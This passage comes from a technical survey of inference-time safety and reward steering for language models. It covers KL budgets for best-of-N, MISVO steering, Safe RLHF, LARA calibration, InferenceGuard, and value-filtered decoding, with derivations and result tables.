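Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule linking over-optimisation to the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues propose one. In their model each response has a normally distributed true reward, and a developer has $M$ comparisons between pairs of responses. For any given prompt, only a fraction $p$ of the responses are relevant. The largest possible gain over the base model is

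$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The $K$ part is the bound derived at the start of this section. The other part comes from the comparison data, which contains at most $2M$ responses, about $2pM$ of them relevant to the prompt. The developer knows nothing about the rest, so they can do no better than find the best of those $2pM$.

Aouad and colleagues recommend setting the budget $K$ close to $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget wastes information in the data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Doubling the number of comparisons $M$ raises the recommended budget by only 0.69 nats, which in best-of-N means roughly doubling $N$. The method they construct to show that such gains are achievable has $\log(p\sqrt{2M})$ in place of $\log(1+2pM)$, and the first is about half the second when $p$ is near 1. The theory therefore gives only the order of magnitude of the right budget.

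They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons of answers to 1,000 prompts. The square-root-of-log rule explained 97–99% of the variation in gold reward and fitted better than linear or square-root growth. It held for best-of-N and the exponential tilt, with and without noise in the preferences. A developer still has to estimate $p$, and the normal distribution leaves out the rare, badly overrated answers that worry Huang and colleagues.

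### Applying the budget to activation steering

Setting a budget for activation steering is harder because its strength is set by the length of a vector, which does not directly measure how far the output will move. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with Minimally Invasive Steering Vector Optimization (MISVO). At each token position $t$, MISVO adds a vector $u_t$ to the model's final hidden state, just before the matrix $W$ that turns it into logits. It optimizes these vectors separately for each prompt, whereas contrastive activation addition uses one fixed vector for all prompts.

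The KL divergence of a whole response is a sum over its tokens, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_u \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim \pi_u}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_u(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Small per-token divergences add up over long answers. A steered model that diverges from the base model by 0.1 nats per token has diverged by 51 nats after 512 tokens. The divergence is also averaged over prefixes that the steered model writes, so changing an early token changes the contexts in which later divergences are measured. Sample-based estimates of this indirect effect are very noisy.

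MISVO avoids the problem by using an approximation. The vector $u_t$ changes the logits by $Wu_t$, and for small vectors the divergence at one token is about half the variance of that change under the base model's probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}_t \approx \frac{1}{2}\,u_t^\top F_t\,u_t = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{v \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(Wu_t)_v\big]$$

The matrix $F_t$ is the Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the token probabilities are to a change in each direction. A vector that raises every logit equally has no effect, however long it is, because softmax depends only on differences between logits. Raising a likely token's logit has a much larger effect than raising an unlikely token's logit by the same amount. The table below compares the approximation with the exact divergence for a vector that raises only one token's logit.

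| Token's base probability | Increase in its logit | Approximate KL | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.111 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0010 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.05 | 6.43 |

In the last row, a push large enough to make an unlikely token the probable choice produces a KL divergence over a hundred times larger than the approximation gives. Entesari and colleagues prove that the gradient of their penalty, which guides the search, matches the gradient of the full KL divergence for small vectors, with an error that grows with the square of the vectors' size. They state that this does not guarantee accuracy for large vectors or stop errors from accumulating during the search.

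In each round of its search, MISVO samples several responses, scores them, and moves the vectors towards those that scored above average. It subtracts a term proportional to $F_t u_t$ to limit the divergence. It estimates $F_t$ once, from the first round, when the vectors are still zero. MISVO returns the best response from any round, so it combines steering with a form of best-of-N.

Entesari and colleagues compared MISVO with best-of-N and with AISP, an earlier method that also adds vectors just before the logits. Each method drew the same number of responses per prompt, 256 for the two smaller models and 1,024 for the two larger ones. Diversity here measures how little a response repeats itself, and coherence again measures how close it is in meaning to the prompt. The results below are for 500 prompts from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset.

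| Model | Method | Reward | Diversity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | Best-of-N | 8.70 | 0.688 | 0.671 |
| | AISP | 9.09 | 0.726 | 0.663 |
| | MISVO | 9.29 | 0.719 | 0.654 |
| Gemma3 4B | Best-of-N | 9.10 | 0.721 | 0.632 |
| | AISP | 9.27 | 0.741 | 0.631 |
| | MISVO | 9.56 | 0.728 | 0.632 |
| Llama3 8B | Best-of-N | 9.78 | 0.700 | 0.671 |
| | AISP | 11.07 | 0.757 | 0.665 |
| | MISVO | 10.80 | 0.716 | 0.672 |
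| Phi-4 14B | Best-of-N | 9.81 | 0.718 | 0.636 |
| | AISP | 10.00 | 0.769 | 0.634 |
| | MISVO | 10.25 | 0.735 | 0.636 |

MISVO achieved higher reward scores than best-of-N on all four models, with similar diversity and coherence. On programming problems with automatic tests, it raised the pass rate from 70.3% to 73.9% on the smallest model and from 73.9% to 76.1% on Gemma, and tied with best-of-N at 73.3% on Llama. On the preference prompts, though, the same reward model guided the search and graded the results, so some of the gain in reward could be over-optimisation. The diversity and coherence measures would not necessarily reveal it.

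Diversity and coherence do not measure divergence either. Entesari and colleagues estimated divergence separately, on 100 prompts with the smallest model, by summing the per-token KL divergence over the base model's own responses.

| Method | Reward | Total vector length | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISVO | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
| Same search, no penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 2,632 | 303.9 |
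| Penalty on sampled KL | 8.49 | 459 | 120.1 |
| Penalty on vector length | 8.39 | 48 | 0.9 |
| Best-of-256 | 8.89 | none | not measured |

AISP's vectors were more than five times as long as those from the search with no penalty, but their KL divergence was less than twice as large, so length is a poor guide to KL divergence. The Fisher penalty cut the divergence by about 70% without lowering the reward. The differences in reward are less certain because rewards varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about 3.

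The missing divergence figure for best-of-256 matters most for the budget view. Beirami and colleagues' bound puts it at no more than 4.55 nats, about a tenth of MISVO's 47.5. The two aren't strictly comparable, because the MISVO figure uses prefixes from the base model and leaves out the final choice of the best response. Even so, best-of-N would need around $10^{21}$ draws for the bound to reach 47.5 nats, so nobody could compare the two methods at that divergence. MISVO gets more reward from the same number of draws, but these results do not show that it gets more reward per nat.

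## The view that safety is a limit to be met first

Some researchers argue that developers should first decide how much harm to permit and then make the model as helpful as possible within that limit, because neither a KL budget nor a penalty for harm guarantees such a limit. A KL budget limits only how far steering moves the output. Developers can subtract a penalty for harm from the reward, but the right weight for the penalty is hard to guess because it depends on the scales of two scorers and on how the base model behaves. Whatever the weight, a large enough gain in helpfulness can still outweigh a serious harm.

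### The constraint in Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, applied this idea to training. They asked crowdworkers to compare responses separately for helpfulness and for harm, and to label each response safe or unsafe across 14 categories. The workers agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of safety comparisons, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. Dai and colleagues then trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harm comparisons and safety labels, so that a positive cost indicates a harmful response and a negative cost a harmless one.

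Dai and colleagues began with a limit on every response, $c(x,y) \le 0$. They considered this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le \tau$$

Training then alternates between updating the model to increase $r - \lambda c$ and updating the weight $\lambda$. The weight is raised when average cost is above $\tau$, the limit the developer chose, and lowered when average cost is below it.

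Three rounds of this training cut the share of harmful responses from 53.08% to 2.45%, as labelled by crowdworkers, and human raters also found the final model more helpful. Each round added new data, including prompts that researchers wrote to provoke harmful answers, so the constraint accounts for only part of the improvement. A comparison with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 better isolates the constraint's effect. In GPT-4's evaluations, very high and very low weights improved either safety or helpfulness at the expense of the other, and weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adjustable weight. In theory, some fixed weight should do just as well. The advantage may come from how the weight changes during training, or the best fixed weight may lie between the values tested.

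### How LARA finds the weight

Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), which Chittepu and colleagues published in 2026, applies the average limit to a frozen model. It starts from this problem:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c] \le \tau$$

The averages cover both prompts and responses. The next step attaches a price $\lambda \ge 0$ to each unit of cost. Here $\lambda$ is a weight on harm, whereas in Controlled Decoding it was the strength of the tilt. The objective becomes

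$$\mathbb{E}[r - \lambda c] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \lambda\tau$$

For a given $\lambda$, this is the budget problem of the previous section with $s_\lambda = r - \lambda c$ as the score, so the best policy is again an exponential tilt:

$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{s_\lambda(x,y)/\beta}$$

Putting this policy back into the objective gives a function of $\lambda$ alone, the dual function:

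$$g(\lambda) = \lambda\tau + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{s_\lambda(x,y)/\beta}\big]\Big]$$

A policy within the limit has an average cost of at most $\tau$, so the terms containing $\lambda$ never lower its score. For every $\lambda$, $g(\lambda)$ is therefore at least as high as the best result any permitted policy can achieve. The lowest value of $g$ is the tightest of these upper bounds. If some policy has an average cost strictly below the limit, this bound is exact, and we can find the best permitted policy by searching for the $\lambda$ that minimises $g$ instead of searching over all policies.

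The derivatives of $g$ make that search easy:

$$g'(\lambda) = \tau - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[c], \qquad g''(\lambda) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_\lambda}(c)\big] \ge 0$$

Since the second derivative is never negative, expected cost never rises as $\lambda$ rises. Increasing $\lambda$ moves probability from higher-cost responses to lower-cost ones, unless all responses to a prompt have the same cost.

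If the average cost at $\lambda = 0$ is already within the limit, no penalty is needed. Otherwise, a binary search tests the midpoint of a range of $\lambda$ values. If the average cost there is above the limit, the search continues in the upper half of the range, and if it is below the limit, in the lower half. Ten steps shrink the range about a thousandfold.

For example, suppose the base model gives two responses with equal probability and $\beta = 1$. Response A has reward 2 and cost 1, and response B has reward 1 and cost −1. Their scores are $2 - \lambda$ and $1 + \lambda$, so the tilt gives A with probability $\sigma(1 - 2\lambda)$. The expected cost is the probability of A minus the probability of B:

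$$\mathbb{E}[c] = \tanh\left(\frac{1 - 2\lambda}{2}\right)$$

| $\lambda$ | Probability of A | Expected reward | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.73 | 1.73 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 1.27 | −0.46 |

With a limit of 0, a search for $\lambda$ between 0 and 2 first tries $\lambda = 1$, where the cost is below the limit, and then $\lambda = 0.5$, where the cost equals the limit. A limit of −0.46 gives $\lambda = 1$. No $\lambda$ can meet a limit below −1, because even a model that always answers B has a cost of −1.

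At $\lambda = 0.5$ both responses score 1.5, so the steered model behaves exactly like the base model. Steering by reward alone would have raised the average cost from 0 to 0.46, and the penalty cancels this increase. An average limit still trades harm against helpfulness, because here each extra unit of cost is acceptable if it brings at least half a unit of reward. The developer chooses the total amount of harm, and this exchange rate follows from the calculation.

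A real model has too many possible responses to sum over, so LARA draws several responses to each calibration prompt from the base model and weights them by $\exp((r - \lambda c)/\beta)$. Testing another $\lambda$ only requires reweighting the same responses. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) also minimised a closed-form dual function in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, but then trained a model on the result. LARA skips the training and passes $r - \lambda c$ to an existing method such as best-of-N.

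### LARA compared with fine-tuning

Chittepu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B to follow instructions and used the resulting models as base models. They calibrated $\lambda$ using 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset that labels helpfulness and harm separately. They first varied the limit for Llama and measured the average cost of best-of-20.

| Limit $\tau$ | Calibrated $\lambda$ | Average cost |
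|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.641 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 |
| −5.00 | not achievable | |

Best-of-20 met every achievable limit. Near the end of the range, further gains in safety require a much larger penalty. Moving the limit from −4.25 to −4.50 multiplies $\lambda$ by ten but lowers the average cost by only 0.14. The calibration is also slightly cautious. It set $\lambda$ at 0.066 for the limit of −3.50, which best-of-20 already met with no penalty.

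The main comparison used limits of −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen, with calibrated $\lambda$ values of 0.6 and 2.0 respectively. A weight that suits one model can therefore be far off for another. Chittepu and colleagues also tested $\lambda = 0$ and a deliberately excessive value, 2.0 for Llama and 3.0 for Qwen. The fine-tuned baselines were Safe RLHF and SafeDPO, a 2025 method that trains directly on preference pairs after adjusting them for safety. GPT-4o-mini and the Beaver reward and cost models, two public scorers from the Safe RLHF project, rated responses to 1,024 BeaverTails test prompts for Llama and 256 for Qwen.

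On Llama, Safe RLHF achieved the best combination of helpfulness and safety under both kinds of rating. The Beaver models rated best-of-20 at $\lambda = 0.6$ as more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless. By the same ratings, best-of-20 was very harmful at $\lambda = 0$, and at $\lambda = 2.0$ it lost helpfulness for little extra safety. GPT-4o-mini rated best-of-20 about level with SafeDPO and gave nearly the same ratings at all three values of $\lambda$, which Chittepu and colleagues attribute to its judging helpfulness and safety together. Only the Beaver ratings therefore support 0.6 as the best of the three settings. The comparison with SafeDPO is also less certain than the one with Safe RLHF, because Chittepu and colleagues had to write their own version of SafeDPO.

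Safe RLHF can make a rare good answer common through training, whereas best-of-20 can only choose among the drafts it has, whatever the value of $\lambda$. With LARA, a developer can change the safety limit with a quick search instead of another training run, but every answer then takes twenty drafts.

The token-level methods did worse. Among them, Controlled Decoding beat ARGS because of how the two score unfinished text, as described earlier, and LARA's penalty makes that difference more important. An answer that will end in dangerous instructions may look harmless for its first few sentences, so ARGS applies the penalty too late. Controlled Decoding predicts the final reward and cost, so it can apply the penalty before the harmful part appears. Its harmlessness rose steadily with $\lambda$ under both kinds of rating. Chittepu and colleagues still describe the calibrated $\lambda$ as a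 heuristic for token-level methods, because these methods don't sample from the tilt over complete responses.

### Whether the average limit holds

For best-of-N, Chittepu and colleagues make the stronger claim that the calibrated $\lambda$ gives the exact solution under the average limit. But best-of-N only approximates the tilt. In the example with two responses, a limit of 0.2 gives $\lambda = 0.30$, and the tilt then has an expected cost of 0.2. Best-of-4 returns A unless all four drafts are B, so its expected cost is 0.875, more than four times the limit. Changing $\lambda$ slightly makes no difference, because A scores higher until $\lambda$ passes 0.5, when the expected cost drops to −0.875.

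Real models behave less abruptly because they have many responses with different costs. The calibration is also closer to best-of-N than the theory suggests. Weighting 20 sampled responses by their exponential scores gives the same result as soft best-of-20, the randomised variant described earlier, and ordinary best-of-20 is the limit as $\beta$ approaches zero. This fits Chittepu and colleagues' advice that $N$ should be at least as large as the number of responses per prompt used in calibration.

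Measuring the average cost of best-of-N itself on the calibration responses would be more direct. For any fixed set of drafts, the cost of the selected draft never rises as $\lambda$ rises, so the same binary search would work. This approach would also remove the dependence on $\beta$, which best-of-N doesn't use. In the two-response example, that dependence means a limit of −0.46 gives $\lambda = 1$ when $\beta = 1$ but $\lambda = 0.55$ when $\beta = 0.1$.

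Chittepu and colleagues prove that the calibrated $\lambda$ approaches the correct one as the numbers of prompts and responses grow. However, their error bound is too loose to be useful at realistic sample sizes, because one term grows exponentially with the range of the scores. If rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, $\beta = 1$, and the search covers $\lambda$ from 0 to 2, this term exceeds 18,000 with 20 responses per prompt. The sweep of limits is much better evidence than the theorem that the procedure works.

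That evidence covers prompts similar to those used in calibration. Suppose dangerous prompts lead to an average cost of 5 and ordinary prompts to an average cost of −5. If 10% of the calibration prompts are dangerous, the overall average is −4. If 30% of real users' prompts are dangerous, it rises to −2, even though the average for each kind is unchanged. To guard against an unlucky sample, Chittepu and colleagues recalculate $\lambda$ on 10,000 random resamples of the calibration set and use the 97.5th percentile. Resampling can't account for kinds of prompts that are missing from the calibration set.

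*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) gives stronger statistical guarantees for a related problem. It calibrates a threshold for when a model built for the main objective should hand over to a more cautious model or a human expert. The guarantees hold for finite samples and any data distribution. However, the standard theory behind such guarantees assumes that new cases resemble the calibration cases, so they may not hold if users start sending different kinds of prompts.

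The limit's meaning also depends on the cost model. In Dai and colleagues' version, the safety labels make zero the boundary between safe and harmful responses. Chittepu and colleagues describe training their cost models with the standard Bradley–Terry loss, which depends only on differences between scores, so zero has no special meaning. They chose a strict limit for Llama because its average cost was already low, and a looser one for Qwen because its base model needed it. These limits reflect what each model could achieve, so someone would still have to decide how much harm is acceptable.

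### Rare but severe harm

A model can fully satisfy a limit on its average cost and still give some dangerous responses. Its average cost is −4 if every response costs −4, but also if 95% of responses cost −5 and the other 5% cost 15. If costs could not be negative, a limit on the average would at least restrict how often severe harm occurs. With an average of 1, for example, no more than a tenth of responses could cost 10 or more. Negative costs remove this protection because very safe responses can offset very harmful ones.

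Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, respond to this problem with a training method called RAD, short for Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance. It compares the full range of costs with that of a reference model. Let $Q(q)$ be the cost that a fraction $q$ of a model's responses do not exceed. Ideally, the trained model's cost would be no higher than the reference model's at every $q$. The constraint that RAD actually uses is

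$$\int_0^1 \max\{0,\ Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q)\}\,dq \ge \kappa$$

This integral adds up the improvements but ignores any quantile where the trained model is worse. If the reference model always has a cost of 0, and the trained model has a cost of −2 in 90% of responses and 10 in the rest, the integral is 1.8, the same as if the worst tenth had stayed at 0. An ordinary average would count the harm in that tenth. RAD can give more weight to the highest costs, which addresses the weakness if the weight is concentrated there. In tests on BeaverTails and on HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, RAD produced more harmless responses than Safe RLHF while remaining competitive in helpfulness.

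### A limit on every response

InferenceGuard returns to the goal that Dai and colleagues set aside, a limit on each response, and pursues it without changing the weights. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, give each response a safety budget $d$ and track how much remains as the model writes:

$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}$$

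Here $c_t$ is the safety cost at step $t$, and $\gamma$, set to 0.999, slightly discounts later costs. With a budget of 10 and no discount, two steps with costs of 4 and 3 leave 3 for the rest of the response. Any response that uses up its budget receives an infinite penalty.

The guarantee holds because a policy with any chance of exceeding the budget has an infinite expected penalty. So if the best policy has a finite expected penalty, it exceeds the budget with probability zero. In mathematical terms, it satisfies the limit "almost surely".

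The theorem assumes that every prompt has at least one response within the budget, since otherwise no policy has a finite penalty. It also assumes that costs are never negative, since otherwise a response could go over budget and recover later. The cost model used in the experiments gives negative scores, so its raw output breaks this second assumption. The theorem also concerns the best possible policy, which the practical method only approximates.

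In practice, InferenceGuard generates 128 continuations of 32 tokens, keeps the best quarter, and repeats. A small network, the critic, uses the language model's internal state to predict whether the finished answer will stay within the safety budget and how helpful it will be. Continuations that seem likely to exceed the budget receive a large penalty. If all of them fail, the method tries again and avoids tokens from the failed attempts. If the second attempt also fails, the method continues with the failed continuations, so the final answer can still be unsafe.

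Ji and colleagues tested InferenceGuard on Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, and on Beaver-7B-v3, the final model from Dai and colleagues' three rounds of training. They also tested two versions of best-of-N. One subtracts a fixed penalty for cost, and the other applies the same budget rule as InferenceGuard.

| Base model | Method | Reward | Average cost | Within budget | Seconds per answer |
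|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Unsteered | 6.15 | 1.33 | 29.47% | 1.1 |
| | Best-of-500, penalty | 6.04 | −1.27 | 52.17% | 145 |
| | Best-of-500, budget rule | 7.78 | 0.42 | 65.74% | 145 |
| | ARGS with cost model | 0.19 | −2.21 | 81.6% | 78 |
| | InferenceGuard with critic | 6.81 | −1.01 | 91.04% | 71 |
| Beaver-7B-v3 | Unsteered | 5.83 | −2.89 | 75.89% | 1.2 |
| | Best-of-200, penalty | 6.61 | −3.62 | 85.8% | 58 |
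| | Best-of-200, budget rule | 9.01 | −2.98 | 97.76% | 58 |
| | InferenceGuard with critic | 10.27 | −2.94 | 100% | 39 |

On both models, the penalty version of best-of-N had a lower average cost than the budget version, but fewer of its responses stayed within budget. Ji and colleagues fixed the penalty weight at 5 instead of calibrating it, so this comparison does not directly test LARA. The budget rule alone brought best-of-200 close to InferenceGuard on Beaver-7B-v3, but InferenceGuard's search made a much larger difference on Alpaca-7B, where safe drafts are scarcer. ARGS with the cost model stayed within budget more often than either version of best-of-N on Alpaca-7B, but its answers were often short and incoherent, which is consistent with its reward of 0.19.

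On Alpaca-7B, 91.04% of responses stayed within the budget and about one in eleven exceeded it, which shows how far the practical method can fall short of the theorem. The 100% on Beaver-7B-v3 is a strong result but doesn't prove perfect safety. Even if Ji and colleagues used all 3,400 test prompts in the dataset, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of about one in 1,100. The same cost model guided the search and graded the results, so its consistent errors would not appear in these figures. The budget also doesn't match human labels closely. In Dai and colleagues' evaluation, crowdworkers labelled 2.45% of Beaver-7B-v3's responses harmful, while 24% exceeded the budget here without the method, though the prompts differed.

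A developer could close the remaining gap by checking each finished response and replacing any that exceeds the limit with a fixed refusal. Every answer would then meet the limit as the cost model scores it, but about 9% of the prompts in the Alpaca-7B test would be refused. The cost model can also misjudge responses. One that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three of their rounds correctly classified 85.83% of responses as safe or unsafe. At that accuracy, a strict limit on every response would still let some harmful answers through and replace some harmless ones with refusals.

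## The view that responses already safe should be left alone

Most responses from a safety-trained model need no correction. In tests by Einbinder and colleagues, the unsteered model answered 76% to 86% of prompts safely, although the prompts came from datasets with many harmful requests. Under a KL budget, changing one of those safe answers counts the same as changing a dangerous one, and under a safety limit it doesn't count at all. Some researchers therefore argue that a method should act only when an answer is heading towards harm, and should otherwise return exactly what the base model would have written.

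Proponents of this view want to avoid unnecessary interventions, which change a response that would have been safe anyway. These interventions can't prevent harm, but they can make the answer less helpful or less coherent, and a safety score doesn't measure that loss. Einbinder and colleagues measure unnecessary interventions as a share of the base model's safe responses, so a rate of 0.05 means that the method alters one safe response in twenty.

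### Filtering tokens by their safety value

Their method, value-filtered decoding, scores a finished response 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is not. The value function from Controlled Decoding then becomes the chance of a safe ending if the base model writes the rest:

$$V(x, y_{1:t}) = P(\text{finished response is safe} \mid x, y_{1:t})$$

At each step, the filter excludes every token that would take the value below a threshold $c$ and rescales the probabilities of the others:

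$$\pi_c(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1}) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{1:t-1})\,\mathbf{1}\{V(x, y_{1:t}) \ge c\}}{Z_c}$$

Here $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and $Z_c$ is the total probability that the base model gives to the allowed tokens. Of all the distributions that obey the threshold, this one is the closest to the base model. For any distribution $q$ over the allowed tokens,

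$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_c) + \log\frac{1}{Z_c}$$

The second term is the same for every $q$, and the first term is zero only when $q = \pi_c$. If the filter excludes nothing, $Z_c = 1$ and the step adds no divergence.

The table below compares the filter with an exponential tilt for a step with three possible tokens.

| Token | Base probability | Value | Filter, $c = 0.5$ | Tilt, $\lambda = 2$ |
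|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.03 |

The filter removes C and keeps A exactly twice as likely as B. The tilt leaves C a small chance and also makes A more likely relative to B, although both will probably end safely. If C were not an option, the filter would change nothing, but the tilt would still shift probability from B to A.

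A correction can be selective without a hard threshold. Einbinder and colleagues also derive the tilt that results from requiring only that the average value of the next token be at least $c$. The tilt's strength changes from step to step and is zero whenever the base model already meets the requirement. The Controlled Decoding baseline in their experiments applies the same $\lambda$ at every step, so comparing it with the filter tests both the shape of the correction and whether it ever switches off, without separating their effects.

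Einbinder and colleagues prove that, with exact values, filtering never makes the expected safety of a response lower than the base model's. Their argument also implies that, with exact values, any threshold $c$ above zero makes every response safe once the filter has found an acceptable first token. The value before each token is the average of the values after it, so if the current value is at least $c$, some next token must also have a value of at least $c$, and the filter always has a token it can accept. When the response ends, its value is either 1 or 0, and only 1 passes. A higher threshold would only make the filter act earlier. If real filters become safer as $c$ rises, it is because a higher threshold leaves more room for errors in the estimated values.

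Einbinder and colleagues estimate the values with a small network trained on the language model's hidden states, using 5,000 prompts with 16 or 24 sampled responses each. For each token, the algorithm draws one candidate and keeps it if its estimated value is at least $c$. If not, it draws 39 more and takes the first that passes. If all 40 fail, it falls back on the one with the highest value. Fallbacks were rare at most settings, but the fallback rate was 68% at the most aggressive setting on HH-RLHF.

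### Limiting unnecessary interventions

Exact values limit how often a safe response can dip below the threshold, because the value is a martingale, meaning that its average next value always equals its current value. A good forecast has this property because a forecaster who expects it to rise should already have raised it. In the example above, the value before the token was $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.80$.

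The limit concerns only responses that end safely, and among those the value tends to rise, but the odds of an unsafe ending, $(1-V)/V$, are still a martingale. In the example, the odds before the token were $0.2/0.8 = 0.25$. Of the responses that end safely, 67.5% go through A, where the odds are 0.11; 30% go through B, where they are 0.25; and 2.5% go through C, where they are 4. The weighted average is again 0.25.

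A martingale that is never negative behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game without credit. Someone who starts with £1 has at most a one in five chance of ever reaching £5, since otherwise their average winnings would be positive. This is Ville's inequality. Here the odds start at $(1-p)/p$, where $p$ is the chance that the base model answers the prompt safely, and the value drops below $c$ when the odds rise above $(1-c)/c$. Dividing the first by the second and averaging over prompts gives the bound:

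$$P(\text{value drops below } c \mid \text{safe response}) \le \frac{c}{1-c}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1-p}{p}\right]$$

If $p = 0.84$ for every prompt, a threshold of $c = 0.5$ gives a bound of 0.19, so the filter would disturb at most 19% of safe responses. At $c = 0.9$ the bound is 1.71, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. The bound is uninformative whenever $c$ is at least $p$.

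The formula averages over safe responses, so prompts that the base model usually answers safely count for more. The average therefore equals $(1-\bar p)/\bar p$, where $\bar p$ is the overall share of safe responses. Suppose half the prompts have $p = 0.98$ and half have $p = 0.70$. The plain average of the odds is 0.22, but the weighted average is 0.19, the same as if every prompt had $p = 0.84$. So a developer can calculate the bound from the overall safety rate alone.

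In practice, the filter uses estimated values, which need not form a martingale. On held-out responses the estimates were off by 0.13 to 0.20 on average, so an estimated value of 0.5 may not mean an even chance of a safe ending. Einbinder and colleagues therefore set the threshold by conformal calibration. They collect the base model's responses to 1,000 held-out prompts, keep the safe ones, and record the lowest estimated value each reaches. They then choose the highest threshold for which at most a target share $\alpha$ of these lowest values fall below it, with a small correction for sample size. With 860 safe responses and $\alpha = 0.05$, at most 42 may fall below the threshold.

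This guarantees that the rate of unnecessary interventions is at most $\alpha$ on new safe responses that resemble the calibration ones, even if the value estimates are poor. Poor estimates lead to a lower threshold, so the filter prevents less harm. The measured rates closely tracked $\alpha$ on all three datasets. However, the guarantee is an average over all safe responses. If a tenth of them concern a sensitive but harmless topic, the filter could alter half of the responses on that topic and no other safe responses, and still meet a target of 0.05.

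### What the filter gains

Einbinder and colleagues used three models (Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-4-E4B) and three datasets (HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF). They ran each method at five strengths and averaged each point over 500 prompts.

| Method | Setting | Values tested |
|---|---|---|
| Value-filtered decoding | $\alpha$ | 0.05, 0.25, 0.45, 0.65, 0.85 |
| Controlled Decoding | $\lambda$ | 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 10 |
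| CARDS | $r^*$ | 0.05, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 0.95 |
| ARGS | $w$ | 0.001, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 |

All four methods used the same value estimates, so the comparison isolates the decoding rule. The same Llama model labelled the training data for those estimates and judged the final responses.

Three plots show the trade-offs between safety and similarity to the base model's response, between safety and helpfulness, and between a separate reward model's score and similarity. The filter was clearly ahead in both plots that involve similarity. This lead comes partly from its design, because it keeps the base model's sampled token whenever that token passes, while Controlled Decoding resamples every token. In the plot of safety against helpfulness, the filter was about level with the other methods and sometimes ahead, but it had no advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF. The helpfulness judge counted a refusal as unhelpful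 even if the user asked for help with a crime, so successful safety interventions often lowered the helpfulness score.

For HH-RLHF, Einbinder and colleagues also plotted safe and unsafe outputs separately. On safe outputs, the other methods reduced safety, similarity and helpfulness, while the filter showed no significant loss. On unsafe outputs, the filter did about as well as the other methods, so its advantage comes from leaving safe outputs alone rather than from making better corrections.

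The filter still has to change many responses to improve safety noticeably. The unsteered model was safe on 84% of HH-RLHF prompts and 86% of BeaverTails prompts. The table below shows results with 40 candidates per step, with standard errors of up to 2.7 percentage points for safety and 3.5 for helpfulness.

| $\alpha$ | HH-RLHF: unchanged | Safe | Helpful | BeaverTails: unchanged | Safe | Helpful |
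|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 85% | 86.5% | 57.0% |
| 0.25 | 64% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 69% | 85.5% | 55.5% |
| 0.45 | 44% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 48% | 90.0% | 56.0% |
| 0.65 | 31% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31% | 92.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.85 | 13% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 15% | 95.0% | 47.0% |

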